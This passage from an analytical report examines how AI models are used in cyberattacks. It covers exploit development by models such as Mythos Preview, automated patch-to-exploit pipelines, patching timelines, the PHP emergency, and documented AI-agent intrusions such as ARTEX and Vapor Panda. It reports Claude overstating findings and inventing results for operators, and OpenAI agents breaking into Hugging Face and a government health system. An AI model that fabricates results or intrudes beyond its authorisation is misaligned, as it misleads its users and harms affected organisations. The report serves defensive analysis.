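Many of these discoveries are of little use to an attacker. In a search that cost about $10,000, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed in FFmpeg, a program that processes video for nearly every major online service. But the flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes where they shouldn't, and Anthropic's researchers think it would be hard to turn into an exploit. The model also found many flaws in the Linux kernel, including some that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of those remotely, because the kernel has several layers of defence.

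In its own test, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and scored the worst crash it caused at each one. The model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories but took full control of the program in only ten cases.

AI models are getting better at building exploits very quickly. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, released about two months later, did so 181 times. It also chained two to four flaws to take full control of Linux machines on which it already had ordinary user access. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which work mainly by making an attack tedious may become much weaker against AI. Defences that block a step of the attack should hold up better.

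Open-weight models were still far behind closed models at exploiting flaws in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a test on 41 recent V8 flaws in which Kimi K3 reached full control in none, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Cheap discovery therefore spreads to ordinary attackers sooner than cheap exploitation, and an attacker who pays $4 to find a browser flaw may still have no way to use it.

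A reliable exploit is also only one part of an intrusion. A V8 exploit might give the attacker a foothold in a web browser at the pump company, but they would still have to escape the browser, find the backups and avoid being noticed. Other intruders don't need a new flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski found that the AI-run campaigns known by mid-2026 had relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They concluded that AI didn't yet give attackers access to well-maintained networks. The Zero Energy results have since weakened that conclusion, at least for an attacker who already has a connection to the network. But for most criminals, a steady supply of new zero-days would only replace the access they already get through known flaws that companies haven't patched.

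## The race between patching and exploitation

An unpatched machine is often in more danger after a patch comes out than before, because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw is.

### What a patch gives away

A patch has to change the flawed code, so anyone with the old and new versions can compare them, and the differences point towards the flaw. An attacker who does this doesn't have to search for a vulnerability and can start on the exploit. With open-source software, the changed lines are public. Many companies publish only the compiled program, so an attacker first has to work out what the altered machine code does, which is slow for a person but much faster for a language model.

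Comparing the patched and unpatched versions may not be enough to produce an exploit, because a release may contain hundreds of unrelated changes, and knowing where a flaw is doesn't always reveal how to exploit it. Still, Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because the material to study is finite.

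Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers who have automated the process of turning patches into exploits. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system continuously compares widely used software before and after each patch, infers what the change reveals, drafts an exploit and runs it with no human involved. Google's analysts found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on an exposed server that also held victims' data. This suggests that its operators had used it on real targets. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the stolen data doesn't show how many victims were breached through patch-based exploits.

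Two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, show how short the interval can be. Attackers were already using them as zero-days in late August 2026. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. On the fourth day, the security firm GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits built the same way. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, an investigation of attacks on these flaws, concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort of developing exploits, fixing them and retrying them across hundreds of systems. The investigation found no new technique. AI therefore eased two of the four constraints, by saving attackers time and replacing their persistence.

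Defenders can also start this race by disclosing a flaw. In February 2026, BeyondTrust disclosed a serious flaw in its remote-access software that an AI research agent called Hacktron had found. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more groups within seven.

### From discovery to installation

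A flaw that a defender finds goes through six stages before users are safe. AI has sped up some of them much more than others.

| Stage | What AI speeds up | What still sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching code, for both sides | The budget for tokens |
| Report | Writing it, whether or not it is true | Confirming the flaw |
| Triage | Reproducing the flaw | Maintainers' judgement of whether it matters |
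| Fix | Drafting a patch | Finding a change that doesn't break other software |
| Release | Attackers' comparison of old and new code | Coordination with everyone who distributes the software |
| Installation | Finding the affected machines | Testing, uptime and machines nobody looks after |

DARPA's contest suggests that drafting a fix is no longer the slow part of patching. Maintainers are slow mainly because a bad fix may break thousands of other people's websites. An attacker whose AI-written exploit fails loses only a few dollars and can try again.

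Triaging vulnerability reports has become a problem in itself. With AI, people can write a convincing report of a nonexistent flaw with almost no effort, and a maintainer still has to check it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports had described real vulnerabilities. He judged about 20% to be AI-written junk, so most of the bad reports were not clearly due to AI. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. If three people spend an hour each on a report and one report in 20 is real, finding each real flaw takes 60 person-hours. Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026 to discourage junk submissions.

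Better models have changed the burden on maintainers without removing it. Outside reviewers confirmed most of the flaws they checked for Anthropic, and a maintainer can't dismiss a real flaw just because a machine found it. Institutions that handle flaws later in the process are also struggling with the volume. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites a count by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of more than 67,000 new entries in the public vulnerability catalogue by late September 2026. Experts expect 96,000 by the end of the year.

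Administrators struggle to know which entries matter. Attackers have exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Markovic. At that rate, about 25 of the 10,740 entries added in August would ever lead to a known attack, and nobody can say in advance which ones. Severity ratings help somewhat. Google rated 58% of the flaws that AI had probably discovered as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others. It rated about 3% of each group above medium, so AI has mostly added flaws that an administrator might reasonably leave until next week.

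### What time to exploit measures

Time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure or fix and its first known use in an attack. Google's average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher gives the latest estimate as −7 days.

The number is negative because it includes zero-days. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch, another two days after and a third 17 days after. The average is −7 days, even though two of the three flaws were exploited only after they were patched. This average combines how long attackers keep zero-days secret with how quickly they exploit patched flaws, and only the second relates to patch comparison.

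In Mandiant's analysis of flaws disclosed in 2023, attackers had exploited 12% of the n-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The overall average time to exploitation that year was five days, but it depends heavily on a few cases. Including the 15 extreme cases that Mandiant excluded would have raised it to 47 days. Most of the fall in this average since 2018 happened before AI models were much use for writing exploits, so AI can't be the main cause of the decline, although it may be keeping it going.

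Other trackers measure the interval differently. VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw's catalogue entry is published, and found that about 29% of the exploited flaws it added in 2025 had been attacked on or before that day, up from about 24% in 2024. By that measure, most exploited flaws are first attacked after publication, although the −7 days figure suggests otherwise. CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities gives the date the agency added each flaw, which may be long after the first attack, so delays calculated from it tend to be too long. All of these sources miss attacks that nobody noticed, so the true intervals are probably shorter.

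Recent counts of exploited flaws are more relevant to AI. Markovic reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026). The monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so n-days rose from fewer than three a month to between six and seven. Flaws that Google rates as high risk increased faster than the total, from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

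Google's analysts suggest that n-days account for most of the growth, and that it is "possible" attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to discover new flaws. They are right to be cautious, because n-days account for only slightly more than half of the increase in the monthly averages. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in August, up from an average of 11 per month earlier in the year. If that average excludes August, zero-days make up about 60% of the growth. Monthly disclosures also doubled between January and August, so attackers had more flaws to choose from whether or not they used AI.

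Zero-days increased in 2025 but remained below their 2023 level. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gives Google's annual totals as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, the 2026 total would be about 132.

### How long installation takes

Administrators have good reasons to delay installing patches. A patch can break software that depends on the program it changes, so a careful company tests it first. Many systems can also restart only at night or at weekends. At the pump company, three people would have to test patches and schedule restarts for every product it runs.

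Data on patching delays are poor. Claw Times, citing the security firm Edgescan's 2025 report, says that companies take an average of 74 days to fix a serious known flaw, and that large companies never fix 45% of the vulnerabilities in their systems. The average covers only fixed flaws, so it makes companies that leave many open look faster than they are. "Never" presumably means that the flaws were still open when Edgescan's data collection ended.

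Verizon's 2024 breach report gives a more useful distribution, for flaws on CISA's list. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them, and about 8% were still open after a year. If organisations had kept halving the remainder every 55 days, only 1% would have been left by then. Patching therefore slows over time, leaving some machines vulnerable for more than a year.

A hypothetical example shows how much the delay matters. A thousand machines run the same flawed program. Administrators patch half of them in the first 30 days, half of the remainder in the next 30, and so on. Exposure is the number of machine-days, meaning one unpatched machine for one day while attackers have a working exploit. If T is the time it takes to patch half the machines and the exploit arrives x days after the patch,

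exposure = 1,000 × (T / ln 2) × 2^(−x/T)

When attackers already have the exploit before the patch, every machine is open for the whole of that earlier period as well.

| Case | Exploit arrives | Half patched within | Exposure (machine-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exploit | 30 days after the patch | 30 days | 21,600 |
| Fast exploit | 1 day after | 30 days | 42,300 |
| Fast exploit, faster installation | 1 day after | 15 days | 20,700 |
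| Fast exploit, much faster installation | 1 day after | 7 days | 9,100 |
| Zero-day | 7 days before | 30 days | 50,300 |
| Zero-day, fix released a week earlier | Same day | 30 days | 43,300 |
| Zero-day, faster installation | 7 days before | 15 days | 28,600 |

If the exploit arrives in a day instead of a month, exposure only doubles, because most machines would have been unpatched for much of that month anyway. Halving the time it takes to install patches cancels the increase.

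Releasing the fix earlier helps much less than installing it faster. If attackers learn of the flaw from the patch, an earlier release doesn't change exposure after release, though it leaves less time for somebody else to find the flaw. Against a zero-day, a fix that comes a week earlier saves 7,000 machine-days. It would have to come about three weeks earlier to save as much as halving the installation time. Earlier fixes matter most when attackers have been using a flaw secretly for months, as spies sometimes do.

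This result is weaker if some machines are never patched. If 100 of the thousand never get the fix, they add 36,400 machine-days of exposure in the first year. Total exposure in the fast-exploit case is then about 74,500 machine-days, and halving the installation time for the other 900 reduces it by only a quarter.

Adding up machine-days also assumes that attackers keep trying at a steady rate. A mass campaign may reach every open machine within hours, and then the number open on that day is what matters. The PaperCut campaign began on the fourth day after disclosure. By then, 912 of the thousand machines would still be open if half get the patch within a month, and 673 if half get it within a week. If automatic updates reach half of the remaining machines each day, only 63 would be open. Cutting the time from a month to a week therefore helps a lot against slow attackers but only modestly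 against automated campaigns.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of an estimated 70% or more of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws that let someone with no account run their own code on a server. Both flaws were in parts of PHP that handle nearly every request, which made them dangerous and hard to fix.

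According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), an outside audit had found one of the bugs two years earlier, in 2024. PHP's security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers or forcing changes on a huge number of add-ons. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code, so it didn't seem urgent, and work stopped and restarted for months.

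In 2026, researchers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's services to examine PHP. On 11 August, the security firm Calif reported two flaws in it, and the PHP Foundation, which employs some of PHP's developers, made them its top priority. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two flaws in their own audits. AI-assisted research helped establish how serious the older flaw was, which settled an argument that people had been unable to resolve.

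The fix still took 71 days from Calif's report to release. In that time the developers had to choose a change that wouldn't break the web and give it to distributors, who prepare the packages that most users install. Everyone involved had to keep the flaw secret, but rumours appeared on social media two days before the release. Calif also accidentally published a video of its exploit working, which the foundation says sped up other people's attempts to build one. The foundation brought disclosure forward by a day, but Greig reports that early on 21 October the distributor Chainguard published software containing the fix before anyone else. For a short time, attackers could compare the old and new versions while most users had no patch to install.

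There is much less evidence of attacks than the alarm suggested. Amazon saw an attempted exploit on 17 October, four days before the patches, but couldn't tell whether it would work on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). On that basis, some headlines described the flaws as "already under attack". The PHP Foundation saw several supposed exploits circulate the evening before the release but found none that worked. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported attempts after disclosure. Within days there were hundreds of purported PHP exploits. Otto describes them as mostly nonfunctional and probably AI-generated, so attackers who download them also have to work out which ones are usable.

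*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates fit, since Calif's report came more than two months before Amazon's first sighting, but a careful attacker could have used either flaw earlier without anyone noticing. Several groups found the same flaws that year, which makes it more plausible that an attacker did too.

Defending against the flaws also caused disruption. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes many administrators spending the day working out whether they ran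 PHP at all, where to get the patched package and how to tell whether it had installed. AI could do much of that work for an organisation that had already given it access to its systems.

It would do less for servers that nobody maintains. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the patch. The scan didn't test whether those machines were vulnerable. Researchers at Cisco estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix. An attacker who needs a year to build a working exploit could still use it on those systems.

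## Documented attacks carried out with AI

Since late 2025, security companies have described a growing number of real intrusions in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. These accounts are the most direct evidence of how attackers use AI outside tests. Their quality varies widely, and the best-known account is one of the most disputed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its agent program, Claude Code. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the program to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

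Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped the victims' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, and that these were quick. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

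Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. That roughly fits the limit set by the remaining human work, since AI could multiply an operator's output by five to ten at most if people still had to do 10–20% of the work. But neither estimate seems to include building the software that split each attack into tasks and handed them to copies of Claude. People did this work, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. AI therefore saved the group time and much of the trouble of coordinating a team, but the group still had to supply its own expertise.

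AI increased the group's persistence less than it could have. An agent can work all night, but Klein said the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. An agent that needs a person's approval has to wait until that person is back at work.

The operators also had to check Claude's work because it often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that such errors may explain why the group got into so few of its targets. But failed espionage seldom becomes public, so it's hard to say whether getting into a handful of 30 targets is a poor result.

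Outside experts objected mainly to the missing evidence. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, so that other organisations can check whether they were attacked. Anthropic published none, although Klein said the company had shared some privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but complained that nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done, or how often people had to step in.

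Other critics were harsher. The security researcher Daniel Card called the disclosure a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw it as an attempt at "regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Easterly's objection is the strongest of these because it applies to the 80–90% figure itself. Anthropic worked out that share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but an ordinary scanning program also works faster than any person. The marketing charge is weaker, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model probably would not dwell on how the model invented results for its users. heise also quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get more out of AI models than everybody else does, but attackers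 have not needed to, because the models have improved for everyone.

### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

The spies in Anthropic's case had to build their own software for directing the agents, but a year later an attacker could download an agentic offensive framework, which is ready-made software that directs one or more AI agents through an intrusion. Developers often write such frameworks for authorised security testing. A Chinese security engineer who goes by "Autumn" published one called ARTEX in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). ARTEX is free and open-source, and it connects to outside language models because it has none of its own. Its web page includes an instruction not to use it on live systems.

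A series of intrusions at South Korean banks became public on 30 September 2026. Shinhan Bank reported that about 25,000 customers were affected and that the exposed data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports 119 affected customers at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. On 6 October, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the attacks had affected at least 68,000 people and seven institutions. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies that exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026).

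The security firm CrowdStrike found servers that it linked to data theft from Korean financial institutions (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The attacker had left folders on the servers open to anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), the folders held ARTEX settings and records of Claude Code sessions, and the targets in those records overlapped with the banks in news reports.

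ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model that the attacker probably reached through a reseller. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and the American model Grok 4.6 in some Claude Code sessions. Because Claude Code can run other companies' models, it is unclear how much of the hacking Claude itself did, and headlines that blamed Claude may have been partly wrong. Using several models also made the attack harder to stop than the 2025 campaign, which Anthropic could shut down by banning accounts. In this attack, each provider could see only part of the activity, and the attacker could move to another model.

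### Whether the attacker was really a beginner

Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's counter adversary operations, told Moon that the attacker was relatively unskilled. When asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, he answered, "All of it." He said the tools found weaknesses in websites and used them to extract data, which used to require specialist knowledge. If he is right, this is the clearest real case so far of AI increasing what the weakest attackers can do.

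Some of the attacker's behaviour looks like a beginner's. An experienced criminal would be less likely to leave records of the attack on an open server, or to need a chatbot's help with selling the data. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and how to find sales groups on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker had used AI to get into the banks, and CrowdStrike thought the motive was probably money, but Bot Mutiny reports that the records showed no specific plan for making any.

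The evidence of the attacker's identity is much weaker. In one session, the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, educated at South China University of Technology. The same user had earlier entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19. A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link to a 26-year-old in Guangdong.

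The CV, if accurate, also counts against Meyers's reading. It would mean the attacker had attended a technical university and could plausibly pass for a security researcher, so "unskilled" may be the wrong word. If the details are invented, they are not evidence of anyone's skill.

In early October, South Korean police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. A group might have included someone skilled in hacking, even if the person typing into Claude Code was not. Police had traced 28 internet addresses, most of which hid the attacker's real location. They raised the number of investigators from 28 to 43 (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*).

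The break-ins were not very demanding either. In several cases the intruders entered through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers rather than the banks' core platforms. Meyers said that these systems had "no security and poor hygiene". He mentioned SQL injection, a technique that makes a website return the contents of its database. Teenagers used it against TalkTalk in 2015, and free tools automated much of it long before language models could help. A determined beginner without AI could perhaps have broken into one of these banks.

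The attacker broke into several targets within about a week. Meyers told reporters that the case was significant because AI let one person attack many targets in a very short time. The evidence that AI saved the attacker time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it supplied all of the skill.

More than one attacker may be responsible for the 16 incidents, since anyone can download ARTEX, and banks that start looking for intruders after a scare may also find unrelated ones. President Lee Jae Myung said only that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. The total of 100,000 people is therefore a poor measure of what a single beginner with AI can do.

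The trial by Yu and colleagues used Claude Code with the same DeepSeek model, and far more participants reached the internal network with AI than without it. The participants were not novices, so the trial doesn't show what a beginner could do, but it makes it plausible that the tools contributed a great deal.

### The same framework in the hands of spies

*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 29 October 2026) describes a much larger ARTEX campaign. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese state-backed group it first identified in 2021. Over 11 days starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. They included foreign ministries on several continents, the presidency and prime minister's office of a European country, and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and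 nuclear energy. These targets have far more to spend on security than a loan broker does.

It is uncertain how many of the targets the group broke into. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports about 140 compromised organisations, because CrowdStrike said that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in. CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine, according to *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026). *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from any government or victim. Nine is the safer number, and it includes extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries.

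Meyers told Kapko that human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is nearly 40 times as many, but it doesn't necessarily mean 40 times as much progress, since agents try many things that fail. In a single intrusion, the group's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the most AISI allowed for a complete run of The Last Ones. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost $140, and at $5 per million it would cost $7,000. A government would readily pay either sum for a foreign ministry's files.

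A human operator still supervised the agents, stepping in to direct the theft of administrators' passwords and to deal with security software. CrowdStrike concluded that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled by hand but did not change the team's mission. Meyers said the attacks were new only in their speed and scale. Vapor Panda had been breaking into networks for years, so it already had the expertise. AI saved it working time and reduced the number of people it had to coordinate.

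This speed may have made the group easier to detect. The SolarWinds intruders picked about 100 companies out of thousands and stayed hidden for months. CrowdStrike exposed Vapor Panda's campaign 12 days after it began, which fits Maschmeyer's argument that larger operations are harder to hide. But the campaign was still running when Kapko wrote about it, so the group may have been willing to tolerate the publicity.

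Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX also makes the framework a poor clue to an attacker's skill, since traces of it in a network could come from an amateur or a government. Microsoft has linked other ARTEX activity, including a supply chain attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise, to a separate Chinese group, Storm-0940.

### Coordinating 44 agents

CyberStrikeAI is another open-source framework for security testing. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, found it on an exposed server that someone had used against Japanese organisations in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the software divided the work among 44 agents, which covered everything from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

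In a short period, the platform checked at least 19 organisations for usable weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. It produced a report on each in the same format, with an index of the evidence. Conti had to pay managers to keep that kind of record and still lost track of its bills. Agents also can't leak each other's chats to the press, although this operator still exposed the whole server.

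The count of 44 agents partly reflects how the programmer chose to divide the work. Each agent is a role that the software assigns to a language model, and a different programmer might have used ten for the same work. The agents may also all share one model's blind spots, whereas 44 people would not. TrendAI describes what happened to the 19 organisations as "validation activity", which is not the same as breaking in. The case is good evidence that software can do a manager's job, but weaker evidence that this leads to more successful attacks.

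TrendAI found two other servers that show how much the role of AI varies. On one, a person led the attack, and a language model helped plan it and write tools. In a 24-day campaign, this person stole land and business records, passwords and email from a mapping server that still had its default password. They also targeted other people's AI systems to get cheap computing power, which suggests that the attacker was short of access to models. On the other server, AI only helped write tools and scripts for an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October. TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases shared an operator.

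Weak security played a large part here, as it did in South Korea. TrendAI wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". AI lets attackers test thousands of systems for such weaknesses at once.

### What a break-in costs

Starting on 25 September 2026, a hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Citing Reuters, Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the hacker spent about $5,000 on tokens from DeepSeek and Anthropic models and did no further work after starting the agents.

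That comes to about $4 per attempt, or $50 per breach at a success rate of 8%. By the profit condition pV > c, a victim is worth attacking if a breach brings in more than $50. The threshold in the earlier example was $5,000, even though AI had already made attempts a hundred times cheaper.

The real threshold is certainly higher than $50, since tokens are only part of an attacker's costs. The $50 figure also assumes that every breach is equally useful, but an attacker who gets into a company's website may still be far from reaching its backups. The hacker's earnings are not public and could be zero. Still, the cost of tokens was clearly not the main obstacle, and the victims included large companies that can afford good security. Such companies run many websites and supporting systems, and an attacker who tries them all needs to find only one that the company has forgotten to secure.

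In another case from October, Dax Raad, the founder of the AI coding platform OpenCode, said that an AI model had been attacking his company's systems "non-stop" for 48 hours. The attackers got into accounts belonging to 1.4% of its users and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. Forlini's account doesn't establish how much a person was directing the model. Simple scripts have long been able to attack a website for two days without a break, but an agent can also change its approach after each failure, as a patient human would.

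### What case reports can show

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. The events of October 2026 showed that criminals can run AI agents against real companies and that spies are willing to do so. Case reports are much weaker evidence of how common or effective such attacks are, partly because of how investigators come across them.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Breaches | Main source of evidence |
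|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 | A handful | Anthropic's records of its own service |
| South Korean finance | At least 16 | 16 companies, perhaps not all by one attacker | Attacker's open folders and victims' disclosures |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | Nine confirmed, about 140 including probable cases | CrowdStrike's monitoring and a controller that was open at times |
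| CyberStrikeAI | At least 19 | None reported | Attacker's exposed server |
| 1,200 websites | More than 1,200 | About 100 | Researchers who spoke to Reuters |

In three of these campaigns, investigators learned a lot because the attackers had left their own systems open. Google found exploit_agent in the same way. Such discoveries can overrepresent careless attackers. If investigators found exposed servers for 20 of 100 careless groups and 1 of 100 careful ones, about 95% of the resulting reports would describe careless groups, though they make up half the total. Anthropic's method misses groups that run open-weight models on their own machines, because those groups leave no records with any AI company.

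Documented attacks leave out groups that nobody has caught. This bias could make AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are. It could also make AI look less useful than it is, if the uncaught groups are the ones that use it best.

Most of these reports come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike and TrendAI sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Anthropic sells the model that the spies used. Their claims are more credible when others can check them. Shinhan Bank announced its own losses, for example, but outsiders cannot test Meyers's judgement that the attacker was unskilled. News coverage can also exaggerate the figures. CyberScoop reported that the group behind the 2025 campaign breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic reported that it targeted about 30 and breached a handful.

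Two accidents provide evidence that doesn't come from a company selling protection. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, Australian officials revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health system in June, and that the company had taken weeks to tell them. Neither disclosure was good for OpenAI, so exaggeration seems unlikely. Both incidents suggest that agents can get into real systems without a criminal expert to guide them, though a leading AI company's agents may be more capable than those available to criminals.

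The hardest thing to learn from a case report is what would have happened without AI. A skilled spy might have got into the same ministry by hand a month later, and a beginner might have used an older tool or given up. For Vapor Panda, the number of organisations the group attacked in a typical fortnight before it adopted ARTEX would be a better comparison than commands per hour. For the South Korean banks, finding out what AI changed would probably require an arrest and then some way of learning what the suspect can do without the software.

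## Trends in attack numbers and official assessments

Attack totals might show what would have happened without AI, which case reports can't. If AI has greatly reduced the resources needed for attacks, attackers should carry out more of them, and a large enough increase should appear in national statistics even if nobody can tell which attacks used AI. So far, the statistics show a much smaller increase than the case reports would suggest.

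### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues looked for a trend in Anthropic's records of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised what the user had done and matched each technique to an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the goals the catalogue then listed.

The risk score adds points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because the points are added, a user who built working malware but had no known victim stays on the list. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, which would give that user a score of zero.

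The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the accounts were split evenly between the halves, the margin of error on that difference is about ±7 percentage points, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a small change in scores can produce a large change in the share above a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average would produce an increase this large.

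Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Detection alone could explain it only if the riskier accounts had become about 2.5 times as likely to be caught, relative to the others, within six months. That would be a big change, so detection probably accounts for only part of the rise. Improvement in the models could account for more. The score includes the model's contribution, and Anthropic released several stronger models during the year, so the same user making the same request could have scored higher at the end of the year than at the start. In that case, the danger did increase, but because of stronger models rather than more dangerous users.

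The study also found a shift, which Guru and colleagues call "subtle", towards the later stages of an intrusion. Searching a network for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while building attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The overall mix of goals stayed much the same. Over the whole year, 560 accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, partly because the scoring gives extra weight to such techniques.

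These accounts are good evidence of what people asked Claude to do before Anthropic caught them, but poor evidence about attackers in general. Four-fifths of them used Claude Code, which probably reflects what Anthropic sells more than what attackers prefer. The sample leaves out everyone who used another company's model or an open-weight one, and everyone who disguised their requests well enough to avoid detection. Anthropic also included only accounts with enough detail to map, which over-represents users who did a lot through Claude. The sample may become less representative over time, since attackers who depend heavily on AI have the most reason to move to a model that nobody monitors.

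Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. This is very likely true, but a selected subset of banned accounts can't establish it. Calculating a rate would require the total number of bans and the number of Claude users, which must have grown a lot.

### What the incident counts show

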